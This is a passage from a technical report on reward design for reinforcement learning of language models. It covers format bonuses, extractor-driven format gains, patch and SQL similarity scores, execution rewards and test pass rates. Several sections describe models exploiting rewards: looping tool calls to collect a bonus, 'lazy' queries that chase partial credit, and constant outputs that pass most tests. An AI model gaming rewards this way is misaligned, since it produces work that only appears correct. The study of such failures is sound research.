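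More generally, let f be the share of tool-using rollouts that are well-formed, a the accuracy of those rollouts, and q the accuracy of a guess that is always well-formed. Tools pay better when

b < (f × a − q) / (1 − f)

The limit depends heavily on how reliably the model uses the syntax. If f rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, the limit rises from 0.125 to 2. If f falls to 0.5, the two strategies are equally accurate overall, and any bonus favours guessing. A bonus that is harmful early in training can therefore become harmless once the model has mastered the syntax. But the model may never get that far, because it only improves at using tools if it keeps trying them.

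He and colleagues had already taught their model the syntax with 2,392 worked examples, but it still stopped making the requests. They then dropped the format reward. An invalid request ended the rollout, so the model could not earn the accuracy reward, but it also no longer earned points for correct formatting alone. Trained this way on Video-Holmes, a set of questions that require finding clues in a video, the model reached 56.1% accuracy, compared with 27.8% for the original model. That gain also includes the effects of the worked examples and other parts of the reward.

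Giving a bonus for every action, regardless of the final answer, caused a different problem. The model sometimes repeated one simple request in a loop or attempted several in one turn, while its reasoning degenerated into repetitive text. The researchers avoided this collapse by giving the bonus only when the final answer was correct.

### Why a format reward sometimes helps

Fan and colleagues found the opposite. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer factual questions by imitating a search engine. The model writes a query between one pair of tags, writes the results from memory between another, and continues until it gives an answer. Adding a format reward improved results on all six benchmarks. The 3B model trained with the reward averaged 35.2% exact matches, and the 8B model averaged 43.1%. Responses became much longer when the models were trained without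 it.

One likely reason is that the bonus was small, at a ninth of the reward for correctness. A correct answer in the wrong layout still earned 0.9, so a model that found a good but untidy way to answer lost little reward. Another likely reason is that the layout described a way of working. Thinking, searching and writing down the results may help a model recall facts and split up a question, while drawing a box around a finished answer doesn't. The models had also already learned to follow instructions, unlike the base models in the experiments with boxes.

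Even so, at the start of training, responses got shorter and the models searched less while they adapted to the format. The larger model later learned to split questions into parts and check itself. The early dip resembles the one in Zhou and colleagues' search agent, but here the format reward didn't stop the models from eventually improving. The experiments differ in model, task and size of the format reward, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

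A fixed layout can also be useful after training, because other software can read it. Fan and colleagues' models used the same tags as an existing search agent, so the researchers could replace invented search results with real ones. With up to three replacements, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 30.2% to 47.9%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell slightly, from 43.1% to 41.6% at best, so connecting a model to a search engine doesn't guarantee that it will use the results well.

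A large bonus isn't always harmful either. Tang and colleagues gave the layout the same weight as a correct answer, and their trillion-parameter model still reached 84.2% on the 2026 AIME after the first stage of training. In single-answer mathematics, a model can follow the layout without giving up any useful way of solving the problem. Once it does so in every rollout, the bonus is the same across the group and cancels out of the advantages. If all the rollouts are wrong but some break the layout, the bonus can still cause an update, whose size depends on how the algorithm normalises rewards.

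The exact wording of the rule also matters. Tang and colleagues compared two format rewards on a smaller model with 104 billion parameters. With one, responses kept growing without any improvement in reward, while with the other the model stopped properly. A rule could allow this growth if it checked that the tags were present but ignored what came after the closing tag, since extra text wouldn't lower the reward. The developer could prevent this by requiring the rollout to end at the closing tag, either in the bonus rule or in a gate like *Magistral*'s.

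### Better answers or better-placed answers

A model can learn a layout without any bonus for it, which makes progress harder to measure. Most evaluations use a program called an *answer extractor* to find the answer in the model's text. If training teaches the model to write its answer where the extractor can find it, its score goes up even if its answers haven't changed.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this by scoring the same outputs twice. One score came from extractors copied from public code. The other came from a fixed extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in ordinary text. The difference between the two measured gains is the *format gain*:

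Format gain = gain with the public extractor − gain with the fixed extractor

On one question about average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B and the version trained by Zeng and colleagues both correctly answered B, but the base model stated it in a sentence and the trained model put it in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes credited only the trained model. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the trained model scored 30.6 points higher than the base model with that extractor, but only 9.8 points higher when the corrected extractor was used on the same outputs. The other 20.8 points, or 68% of the measured gain, came from format.

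Lyu repeated this for four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The three tests were multiple choice and covered other subjects. The average improvement was 22.5 points with the public extractors but only 4.0 with the fixed one, so 82% of the measured gain came from format. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, the figure was 77%.

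Models can evidently learn a format without a format bonus. Three of the four trained models in the study came from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, whose default reward had no format bonus, yet all four had learned to use boxes. Among the multiple-choice outputs outside mathematics in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 27% of the base models' outputs contained a box, compared with 58% after training.

The 82% depends on the extractor, so it isn't a general estimate of how much of RLVR's progress is illusory. Most of it comes from extractors that look in the box first. An extractor that also read letters in the text measured a gain of only 1.0 point on the ARC-Challenge outputs, less than the fixed extractor did. *SimpleRL-Zoo*'s own evaluation used a script based on that extractor's code, so much less of its published gains may come from format. In a separate pair of models with 32 billion parameters,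 where the base model already boxed nearly every answer when the prompt asked for it, format accounted for just 2% of the improvement.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to mathematics. On the two free-form mathematics tests in the study, 96% to 97% of the answers that the fixed extractor could read were in responses with a box, both before and after training. The extractors that read only boxes therefore measured almost no format gain on these tests.

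### The dispute over format-only rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested formatting more directly by rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for producing a box, whatever was inside it. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 13.8 points, according to Lyu's summary of the study. This was about half the gain from rewarding correct answers.

The box may have helped the scoring program find answers the model was already giving, or learning to write the box may have changed how the model solved the problems. The rise in accuracy fits both explanations. Either way, a reward that contains no information about the right answer can produce a large measured improvement, so a rising score doesn't show that the model has learned from the correctness part of its reward.

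Critics have focused on the starting scores behind gains like this one. Lyu cites a 2025 essay in which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base-model scores in seven reinforcement learning papers with official figures. Most of the papers reported lower scores than the official ones, which Chandak and colleagues attribute partly to answer format and parsing. If an evaluation misses many of a base model's correct answers, training can appear to improve the model just by making those answers readable to the parser.

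Starting scores may account for some of the gain in *Spurious Rewards*. If 13.8 points was about half of the gain from rewarding correct answers, the full gain was roughly 28 points. Zeng and colleagues trained the same base model on correctness alone, and its score on the same test rose 16.6 points, from 63.6% to 80.2%. A 28-point gain from that starting score would have reached about 92%, so the two studies probably measured quite different starting scores, although differences in training could also explain part of the gap.

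Other researchers have tried to remove the advantage of familiarity with a test. Lyu reports that Wang and Heckel (2026) first adapted every model, including the base models, to each benchmark's format and question type, and that most of the difference between the base models and their trained versions then disappeared. But this adaptation was itself a form of reinforcement learning, and it may have taught the base models more than formatting. Two other studies from 2026 controlled the prompt format instead and found that part of the gain from training remained.

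Training also seems to produce improvement that formatting can't easily explain. Zeng and colleagues measured how often Mistral-Small-24B solved a competition problem at least once in k attempts. The trained model stayed between 13 and 30 percentage points ahead of the base model as k increased to 128. If the base model could already solve the problems but only sometimes wrote its solutions in a readable form, 128 attempts should have closed most of the gap.

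Developers can check for a format gain without retraining by scoring stored outputs with a second extractor. Lyu found that the choice of extractor changed the measured improvement by a median of 15 points on identical outputs. It also helps to report how often the extractor finds any answer in the base model's text, which developers can measure before training. If the rate is low, much of the later improvement may come from answers the base model already gave but the extractor missed.

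## Partial credit for resembling a reference answer

A format reward depends only on an answer's layout. To give partial credit for content, a verifier needs something to compare the answer with. Many training sets supply a *reference answer*, such as the code change a developer made to fix a bug or a database query that an expert wrote. A *similarity score* measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the reference. It takes little compute, doesn't require running any code and avoids most zero-variance groups. But two programs can share almost all their text and behave differently, or share little text and behave the same.

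### How the scores work

Python's standard library has a tool for comparing texts called SequenceMatcher. It finds the longest run of characters that two strings share, then searches the text before and after that run in the same way until nothing more matches. Its score is

similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of matched characters and T is the total number of characters in both strings. Identical strings score 1, and strings with no character in common score 0.

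Suppose the correct line of code is `if x >= 0:` and the model writes `if x > 0:`, which wrongly excludes zero. The correct line has 10 characters, counting spaces, and the model's line has 9. All 9 match, so the buggy line scores 18/19, or about 0.95. The line `if 0 <= x:` does exactly what the correct line does, but it scores only 14/20, or 0.70, because SequenceMatcher matches just 7 of its 10 characters. The edit-distance score from the film quotation experiment, 1 − D/n, ranks the three lines in the same order.

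| Line the model writes | Correct? | 2M/T | 1 − D/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if x >= 0:` | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `if x > 0:` | No | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| `if 0 <= x:` | Yes | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If these three lines formed a GRPO group scored by 2M/T, their advantages would be about +0.90, +0.50 and −1.40. Training would make the bug more likely and the correct alternative less likely. A real group would usually also contain much worse attempts, and the score could rank a near miss above those. But as the model improves and more of its attempts come close, misrankings like this one make up a larger share of the training signal.

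Other formulas treat near misses more strictly. *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward for database queries of 1/(x + 1), where x is the number of textual changes between the query and the reference, as counted by a language model. A single change halves the reward, and even a correct query gets only 0.25 if it differs from the reference in three places.

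When the answer is a sequence, a developer can instead count how many items match the reference before the first mistake. This *prefix match* would suit the star graphs on which Prakash and Buvanesh's model never found a path. A path that started down the wrong arm would earn almost nothing, while one that chose the right arm and went wrong halfway would earn about half the credit. This works because each graph has only one correct path. If a problem had several valid solutions, a prefix match would give almost no credit to one that began differently from the reference.

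### Training on developers' patches

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used SequenceMatcher to train a model to fix bugs in real software. Running a real project's tests takes a lot of compute, and many projects lack an environment for running them automatically. Public code repositories, however, record how developers fixed millions of past bugs.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, copied 4.6 million repositories from the code-hosting site GitHub. After filtering, they had about 11 million accepted *pull requests*, which are sets of proposed changes to a project's code. For reinforcement learning, they selected high-quality examples that fixed a reported bug and left out every repository that appears in their main test. Each prompt contained the bug report and the full text of the relevant files. It also included some files that needed no change, because in earlier experiments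 a model given only the changed files learned to edit every file in the prompt.

The model reasoned about the bug and then wrote its edits, which a program converted into a *patch*, a standard listing of changes to the code. The reward was

R = −1 if the format was wrong

R = similarity between the model's patch and the developer's patch otherwise

The similarity was the SequenceMatcher score, from 0 to 1. (The one-line example above illustrates the formula and isn't from the SWE-RL data.) Comparing patches instead of whole files matters a great deal. If the correct file had 1,000 characters and the bug was one missing character, a model that changed nothing would score 0.9995 if whole files were compared.

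Training started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and ran for 1,600 steps of GRPO. Each step used 32 bugs with 16 rollouts per bug, so the program scored about 819,000 patches without running any of them. The researchers then tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests to check patches for 500 real software issues. In the comparison below, each model made one attempt per issue and received the files that needed changing.

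| Model | Edits in the correct format | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Same model after supervised training | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Same model after SWE-RL | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the rise from 5.4% must come from the format, since the original model rarely wrote an edit that the software could apply. When it did, it fixed the issue 44% of the time, compared with 36% for the model trained with SWE-RL, although it may have managed the format mostly on easier issues. The comparison with supervised training is more informative because both trained models had mastered the format. The SWE-RL model fixed 26 more issues than the supervised model, a difference of 5.2 percentage points. The supervised model was trained on worked solutions based on the same pull requests, mixed with general coding and conversation data.

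The model's best-known result, 41.0% on the same benchmark, came from a larger system that generated 500 patches per issue and used tests to help choose one. Tests contributed to this result only after training. With 20 patches per issue, the system fixed 33.6% of issues.

SWE-RL also raised scores on tasks that weren't in its training, but part of the gain again came from formatting. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 73.7% when the scorer accepted only one answer layout, but only from 70.9% to 73.7% when it also accepted boxed answers. The gains were larger on CRUXEval, which tests reasoning about what short programs do, at 11 to 14 points.

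To test whether the graded score was necessary, Wei and colleagues trained a second version with an exact-match reward. A patch identical to the developer's earned 1, any other well-formed patch earned 0, and a malformed one still earned −1. The average reward stayed at about zero to the end of training because the model almost never reproduced a developer's patch character for character. This version learned the format about as well as the first but fixed fewer issues. This is consistent with how GRPO works, since it learns from differences in reward within a group of rollouts. The difference between −1 and 0 is enough to teach the format, but once every rollout is well-formed, nearly every group gets all zeros and there is no difference left to learn from.

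The experiment shows that, of two rewards that compare text, similarity works better than exact match. Exact match is a weak baseline, though, because it rejects nearly every correct patch. The researchers didn't train a version with a reward from running tests, which would accept any patch that worked. They acknowledge that their similarity score may discourage the model from exploring solutions that work equally well but look different.

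### Better syntax or better repairs

In *Satori-SWE*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared the same kind of similarity score with a reward model trained to classify patches as correct or incorrect. They started with a Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct model that had already had some supervised training on developers' patches, and rewarded it for improving on an earlier attempt's score. The table gives results on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, again with the right files supplied.

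| Training | Issues fixed | Patches with valid syntax | Fixed, as a share of valid patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 137 | 427 | 32% |
| Then string similarity | 140.7 | 478 | 29% |
| Then reward model | 171 | 404 | 42% |

String similarity removed more than two thirds of the syntax errors but fixed fewer than four extra issues on average. This is roughly what one would expect from a score that counts characters, since brackets, indentation and variable names make up most of a patch, and the one operator that decides whether the patch works hardly affects the score. The reward model fixed 34 more issues but produced 23 more patches with syntax errors. Using both scores together fixed the most issues, at 179.3.

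The result seems to conflict with SWE-RL, but the two began with very different models. Zeng, Shen and colleagues used a model whose patches already had valid syntax 85% of the time, so it had less to gain from learning to write well-formed code. SWE-RL started with a Llama model that put only 12% of its edits in the right format. Syntax alone can't easily explain SWE-RL's results, though, because it also beat a supervised model that had mastered the format. SWE-RL used a larger model and far more data, and either might have let the model learn more from the same kind of score. On this evidence, training on a similarity score reliably teaches a model to write code that looks right, and sometimes teaches it more than that.

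In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tried to score what a patch does without running it, so that they could train on more than the roughly 10,000 problems that earlier projects had managed with executable environments. They prompted a second language model, Kimi-Dev-72B, to judge whether the trained model's patch and the developer's patch were equivalent in meaning, and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the reward. An exact copy earned 1, unreadable output earned −1, and a patch that left the code unchanged earned 0.

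They compared this judgement with ordinary text similarity on a 14-billion-parameter model. They also tried setting every similarity below 0.5 to zero. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues fixed, averaged over four attempts, first with the right files supplied and then with the top four files from their own search.

| Reward | Right files supplied | Files from search |
|---|---|---|
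| Before this training | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Text similarity, zero below 0.5 | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Model's judgement | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Model's judgement, zero below 0.5 | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that text similarity below 0.5 is unreliable, because ignoring it improved results, and that the model's judgement is useful even when it is low. Both conclusions are plausible, but the evidence is weak. Ignoring text similarity below the cutoff improved results by 0.2 and 0.4 points, which is one or two issues out of 500. The model's judgement beat plain text similarity by 0.4 points with the right files and 1.1 points with the search, and differences of this size could be chance.

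A cutoff may also help because GRPO can turn a tiny difference between two hopeless patches into a full-size update, and setting both scores to zero prevents this. However, groups of poor patches then have zero variance again. A cutoff also doesn't fix the errors in the toy example, where the bug and the correct alternative both score well above 0.5. A judge that understood the code could correct both errors, but it is a learned model, so training may produce patches that it wrongly approves.

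### Comparing database queries

Database tasks avoid part of this problem because running a query usually takes little compute. In *text-to-SQL*, a model translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The verifier can run the model's query and the reference query on the same database and compare the results. This *execution reward* doesn't depend on how the model wrote its query, but *Progress-SQL* (2026) notes that it is highly sparse.

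In *Reasoning-SQL* (2025), Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues proposed four partial rewards to deal with this. One measured *schema linking*, or whether the query used the right tables and columns. Another measured the overlap with the reference query in *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words or symbols. The other two came from a syntax check and another language model's feedback.

A schema score can be a simple fraction. The version in *ReEx-SQL* (2025) is

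schema overlap = (reference tables and columns that the query also uses) / (all tables and columns in the reference)

This fraction has no penalty for extras, so a query that mentioned every table and column in the database would score 1.

*Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a question that shows what these scores can miss: "How many female students are enrolled?" Suppose the reference query is `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students WHERE gender = 'F'`. The table below scores four possible answers by how many pairs of neighbouring words or symbols they share with that query. The scores were calculated for this report as an illustration.

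| Query | Result | Schema overlap | Word-pair overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Looks for 'Female' instead of 'F' | Wrong | 1 | 6/7 |
| Joins an unneeded table | Right on this database | 1 | 6/7 |
| Uses a column that doesn't exist | Fails to run | 1/2 | 5/7 |

The overlap scores don't distinguish the second query from the third, although only the third returns the right number. The fourth query scores lower because it is further from the reference. That difference could help a model that often invents column names, but running the query would reveal the same mistake.

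### Overlap or execution

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, argued for a much simpler reward. The researchers, most of them at the data company Snowflake, describe it as based "solely on execution correctness", but it had three levels:

- 1 if the query returned the same result as the reference
- 0.1 if it ran but returned a different result
- 0 otherwise

An executable but wrong query therefore earned 0.1, a small bonus for valid SQL that requires no resemblance to the reference. In a GRPO group with no correct query, this bonus can still produce a full-size update towards queries that run. Other projects gave more credit for running. The execution part of the reward in *ReEx-SQL* gave 1 point for running and another for the right result, so a wrong query that ran could get half of the execution points.

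Yao and colleagues compared their reward with the one in *Reasoning-SQL* by training the same base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, on questions from the same collection. Accuracy is the share of queries that returned the right result.

| Test | *Reasoning-SQL* | *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD, development set | 64.21% | 66.49% |
| Spider, test set | 81.43% | 87.20% |
| Spider-DK | 73.03% | 75.10% |

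The method with the simpler reward did better on all three tests, but the two methods also differed in other ways. The *Reasoning-SQL* team had used language models to filter the training questions. Yao and colleagues removed questions whose reference query returned nothing, since a wrong query that also returns nothing would match it. They also took the *Reasoning-SQL* figures from its publication and weren't sure whether that team had given its model extra help with the schema. Such details can matter as much as the reward. With a larger model, changing only the prompt raised accuracy on the BIRD development set from 67.9% to 70.5%, slightly more than the gap between the two methods.

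Yao and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that finer-grained rewards made their models "lazy", meaning that the models collected easy partial rewards instead of writing correct queries. Simple rewards have continued to do well. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, a later Databricks model trained with a simple verifiable reward scored 73.56% on the BIRD test set, compared with 71.83% for the largest Arctic model. These scores show that good results don't require partial credit, but they don't show that partial credit would have hurt either model.

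In *TRUST-SQL*, Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test by changing the reward within one training setup. Their agent doesn't know the database's structure in advance, so it has to explore, state which tables and columns it will use, and then write the query. The main reward was 1 for a correct result and 0.2 for a query that ran but returned a wrong one, plus 0.1 for following the procedure. The agent received an additional schema reward of 1 only if its stated tables and columns exactly matched those in the reference query and its final query was also correct.

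| Use of the schema reward | Accuracy on BIRD |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Added to the final reward, weight 0.25 | 58.7% |
| Applied only to the exploration steps, weight 0.25 | 64.5% |
| Applied only to the exploration steps, weight 0.375 | 54.2% |

Adding the schema reward to the total made the agent slightly worse. Ordinary GRPO doesn't separate choosing tables from writing the query, so credit for choosing the right tables also reached the query's tokens. Jian and colleagues then calculated a separate advantage for the schema reward and applied it only to the text up to the point where the agent named its tables. With this change, the schema reward improved performance by 3.6 points. When the reward had too much weight, it encouraged the agent to keep exploring at the expense of writing a good query.

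It was important to give the schema reward only when the query was correct. When the agent could earn it regardless of the result, accuracy fell to 52.7% and the agent took the most turns. A graded version kept the condition and required the agent to name every table and column it needed, but gave reduced credit if it named too many. It reached 64.0%, about the same as the all-or-nothing version. A reward available only after success can't help a model that never succeeds, so here it mainly helps distinguish which successful attempts explored the database well.

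These results may not carry over to every model. Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found in *Think2SQL* that the effect of a denser reward depends on the model's size and on how the algorithm scales advantages. This could explain some of the disagreement between studies, since they used models of different sizes and different versions of GRPO.

### Errors that a correct result hides

An execution reward has its own weakness, which is that it can't penalise an error that leaves the result unchanged. Nair and colleagues express this as a quantity that they call *reward error sensitivity*:

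sensitivity = |average reward of queries with the error − average reward of queries without it|

If the sensitivity is zero, queries with the error get the same advantage on average as queries without it, so training does not systematically discourage the error. The error may still become rarer by chance, or because it tends to occur alongside other errors that the reward penalises.

The same measure applies to similarity scores. Two queries that join tables on different columns may differ by only a few words, so n-gram overlap barely separates the right join from the wrong one. Comparing the queries' structure separates joins much better, but it can't detect when a query ignores background information supplied with the question.

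Nair and colleagues tested their argument in a simulation of GRPO without training a language model. Each simulated query had a 20% chance of containing a join error and a 30% chance of containing an error in its filter conditions. When join errors never changed the result, 2,000 steps with an execution reward left the join-error rate at 20% but reduced the filter-error rate to 0.4%. When 30% of join errors changed the result, the join-error rate fell to 5.4% after 500 steps. With a reward that also penalised detected errors, it fell to 2.1%, or 3.3% if the detectors made mistakes. The simulation confirms the mathematics, but the researchers built the errors and the detectors into it, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a real model.

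They also say the Arctic reward gives credit only for correct results, omitting the 0.1 for queries that run. In their account, a query that looks for 'Female' instead of 'F' scores the same as a completely invented one. Under the actual Arctic rule, the 'Female' query would score 0.1, while a query that named nonexistent tables would fail to run and score 0. This doesn't affect their main argument, because the extra level can't reveal an error in a query that already returns the right result.

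Snowflake's *Arctic-Text2SQL-R2* (2026) reports encountering "reward collisions" in practice, in which a wrong query happens to return the right result on the training database. For example, a query that should remove duplicates but doesn't will look correct if the data contains no duplicates. Similarly, a query for the top five customers that handles ties wrongly can still return the right result if there is no tie for fifth place.

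The developers made the comparison of results stricter. Where that wasn't enough, they listed likely near-miss queries for a question and added rows to the database until each one returned a different result from the reference query. They report that these patterns appeared in a meaningful share of the tasks that the new model solved and its predecessor didn't. They changed the training data and other parts of the training at the same time, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the reward.

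Adding rows would also expose the unneeded join in the student example. If one student were enrolled in two courses, the join could count that student twice. Extra rows can't expose an unnecessary subquery that leaves the result correct whatever the database contains. Such a subquery makes the query slower or harder to read, and a developer who wants to discourage it has to examine the query as well as its result.

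## Credit for passing some of the tests

A database query usually gives one result to compare with the reference, but a programming problem can come with dozens of tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. A binary reward pays only if the program passes all of them. The *pass rate* gives partial credit instead:

pass rate = tests passed / tests run

A program that passes 15 of 20 tests earns 0.75. The verifier runs the tests anyway, so this score takes little extra compute, and it needs no reference program or second model.

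Unlike a similarity score, a pass rate measures behaviour. Renaming every variable in a program can lower its similarity to a reference but leaves its pass rate unchanged. But the pass rate counts every test equally, even though some tests are much harder than others and many check nearly the same thing.

### A fixed answer that passes most tests

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) prepared problems for *Agnostics*, a method for training models to write less common programming languages. In one problem, the model must write a program that reads a whole number and prints True if it isn't prime and False if it is. If the tests used the numbers 2, 4, 7, 9, 10, 12, 15, 21, 25 and 91, a program that ignores its input and always prints True would pass eight of the ten tests, because only 2 and 7 are prime.

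| Program | Pass rate | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 1 |
| Always prints True | 0.8 | 0 |
| Tries possible divisors but stops just before the square root | 0.7 | 0 |
| Prints True for even numbers only | 0.4 | 0 |
| Finds primes correctly but swaps True and False | 0.0 | 0 |

The program in the third row fails on 4, 9 and 25 and scores lower than the program that does nothing, even though changing one `<` to `<=` would fix it. If the four wrong programs formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be about +1.04, +0.72, −0.24 and −1.53, so training would favour the constant answer most.

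Different tests would change the ranking. If the primes are 2, 3, 7, 11 and 13 and the other numbers are 9, 10, 12, 21 and 91, the program that always prints True earns 0.5 and the one that stops too early earns 0.9. The program with the swapped answers still earns nothing, although swapping two words would make it correct.

### Comparisons with a binary reward

While developing *Magistral*, Mistral tried rewarding code by the fraction of tests it passed. On competitive programming problems, all the answers in a group often received the same reward, and Mistral's training discards such groups. In a 250-step test with a 24-billion-parameter model, the fractional reward cut the discarded data to about a third. But the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems, and its answers lengthened more slowly. Mistral kept the rule that code must pass every test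 to earn the reward. It suspects that partial rewards reinforce incorrect solutions, though a 2% difference in one short run is weak evidence for that.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems for 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. Only the reward differed between the paired runs. They also tried a second algorithm, RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

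The table shows results on 403 new problems. *Pass@1* is the chance that one sampled program passes every test, and *pass@16* is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
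| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Rewarding the pass rate made little difference to pass@1, except for Qwen3-4B, which scored worse. It consistently lowered pass@16, by about two points in each of the four comparisons, though that is only seven to nine problems each time and all four comparisons use the same test problems.

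With GRPO, the DeepSeek model at first learned faster when rewarded for its pass rate than with a binary reward, but the binary run then caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the differences between partly correct programs when fully correct ones are scarce.

Partial credit is promising mainly because it might help a model solve problems on which a binary reward gives no signal. To check this, the researchers counted a problem as solved if any sampled program passed all its tests. By this measure, rewarding the pass rate didn't let the DeepSeek model solve a separate set of hard problems. The models trained with GRPO on the two rewards differed on only 97 of the 3,521 training problems. The model trained on the binary reward solved 52 of these, and the one trained on the pass rate solved the other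 45. On the test problems, the counts were 15 and 8, a gap that could easily be chance.

Two refinements didn't help much either. Giving harder tests more weight resulted in 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. Using the pass rate for the first 256 steps and then the binary reward resulted in 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the binary reward throughout. The switch seems to have avoided the loss in pass@16, but the early lead brought no lasting benefit.

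### Partly correct programs that pull in different directions

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that programs tend to pass or fail all their tests together, which would make the pass rate nearly binary. Among the groups with any variance in reward, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and 47.2% of the programs in those groups had passed some tests but not all.

They then tested whether the updates made correct programs more likely. They took 392 problems on which none of the 16 rollouts from an early version of the model was fully correct, and obtained a correct solution to each from DeepSeek-R1. For each problem, they made one small GRPO update based on the pass rates and measured the change in the model's probability of producing that solution. The change was close to zero. Individually, some rollouts made the solution more likely and others made it less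 likely, so their effects largely cancelled out.

When the researchers added a correct program to each group for comparison, the update clearly favoured the reference solution. This isn't surprising, because the added program was a rewritten version of that solution. The test also tracked only one correct solution per problem, so it could miss an update that made a different correct solution more likely. The experiment supports the claim that the early signal is weak, but the signal is probably not as weak as the results suggest.

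To find out which programs the pass rate favoured, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare each failed program with the reference. They called a program helpful if a small change could fix it, and harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a rule of thumb or ran too slowly. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds, and in 116 of those (36.5%) the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one.

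In one example, a program must replace each entry in a grid with the product of all the other entries, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the entries into one enormous number, then divided, and passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another kept its numbers small, as an efficient solution would, but had a logic error and passed fewer tests.

The 36.5% also means that the pass rate ranked a near miss first, or tied for first, in most groups. That figure stayed between 29% and 37% when the researchers changed the instructions or used GPT-5.4 as the judge. In 57% of groups, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage, but that share fell to between 22% and 42% with other instructions or the other judge. The original instructions included each program's pass rate, which may have influenced the labels.

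### Weighting the tests

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, attribute the problem to the mix of tests. They call a test easy if over 80% of a model's programs pass it. Before training, more than 90% of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B on 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of competition problems. Two other collections gave similar figures, and training made more of the tests easy.

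A test that every rollout passes does no harm, because it cancels out of the advantages. But one careless mistake can fail dozens of tests that almost every rollout passes, and this can outweigh progress on a rare hard test. Wang and colleagues call this *cardinality bias*, because the number of easy tests matters more than what they check.

Their method, VeRPO, gives each test the weight

w = exp(−2ρ) / N

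where ρ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test, and N is roughly the number of tests with a similar share. The top of the fraction favours hard tests, and the bottom reduces the weight of tests that come in large numbers. The researchers illustrate this with a problem that has 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20% pass.

| | Program A | Program B |
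|---|---|---|
| Easy tests passed | 90 | 50 |
| Hard tests passed | 0 | 5 |
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Score with difficulty weights only | 13.5 | 10.85 |
| Score with the full weights | 0.135 | 0.41 |

Weighting by difficulty alone doesn't put B first. With the full weights, the easy tests are worth about 0.15 in total and the hard ones about 0.67. But using the formula means assuming that B is the more promising program, and B fails half of the tests that nearly every other program passes. Whether B is closer to a correct solution depends on why it fails them.

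VeRPO adds this weighted score to a binary reward for passing all the tests. The binary part shrinks by 5% with each attempt, to encourage early success. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 problems, giving it up to four attempts at each and showing it the test results between attempts. They tested several combinations, and the table shows pass@1 on two of their five benchmark comparisons.

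| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, ordinary GRPO | 30.50% | 31.61% |
| Pass rate alone | 29.64% | 29.41% |
| Difficulty weights alone | 30.28% | 35.23% |
| Full weights alone | 31.14% | 37.62% |
| VeRPO's binary part alone | 30.64% | 34.68% |
| Binary part and pass rate | 32.00% | 35.75% |
| Binary part and difficulty weights | 30.57% | 35.11% |
| Binary part and full weights (VeRPO) | 33.07% | 40.44% |

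The pass rate alone did worse than ordinary binary training on three of the five benchmarks and slightly better on the other two. But adding it to VeRPO's binary part gave slightly better results than the binary part alone on four of the five. On this evidence, a pass rate is more useful as an addition to a binary reward than as a replacement for it.

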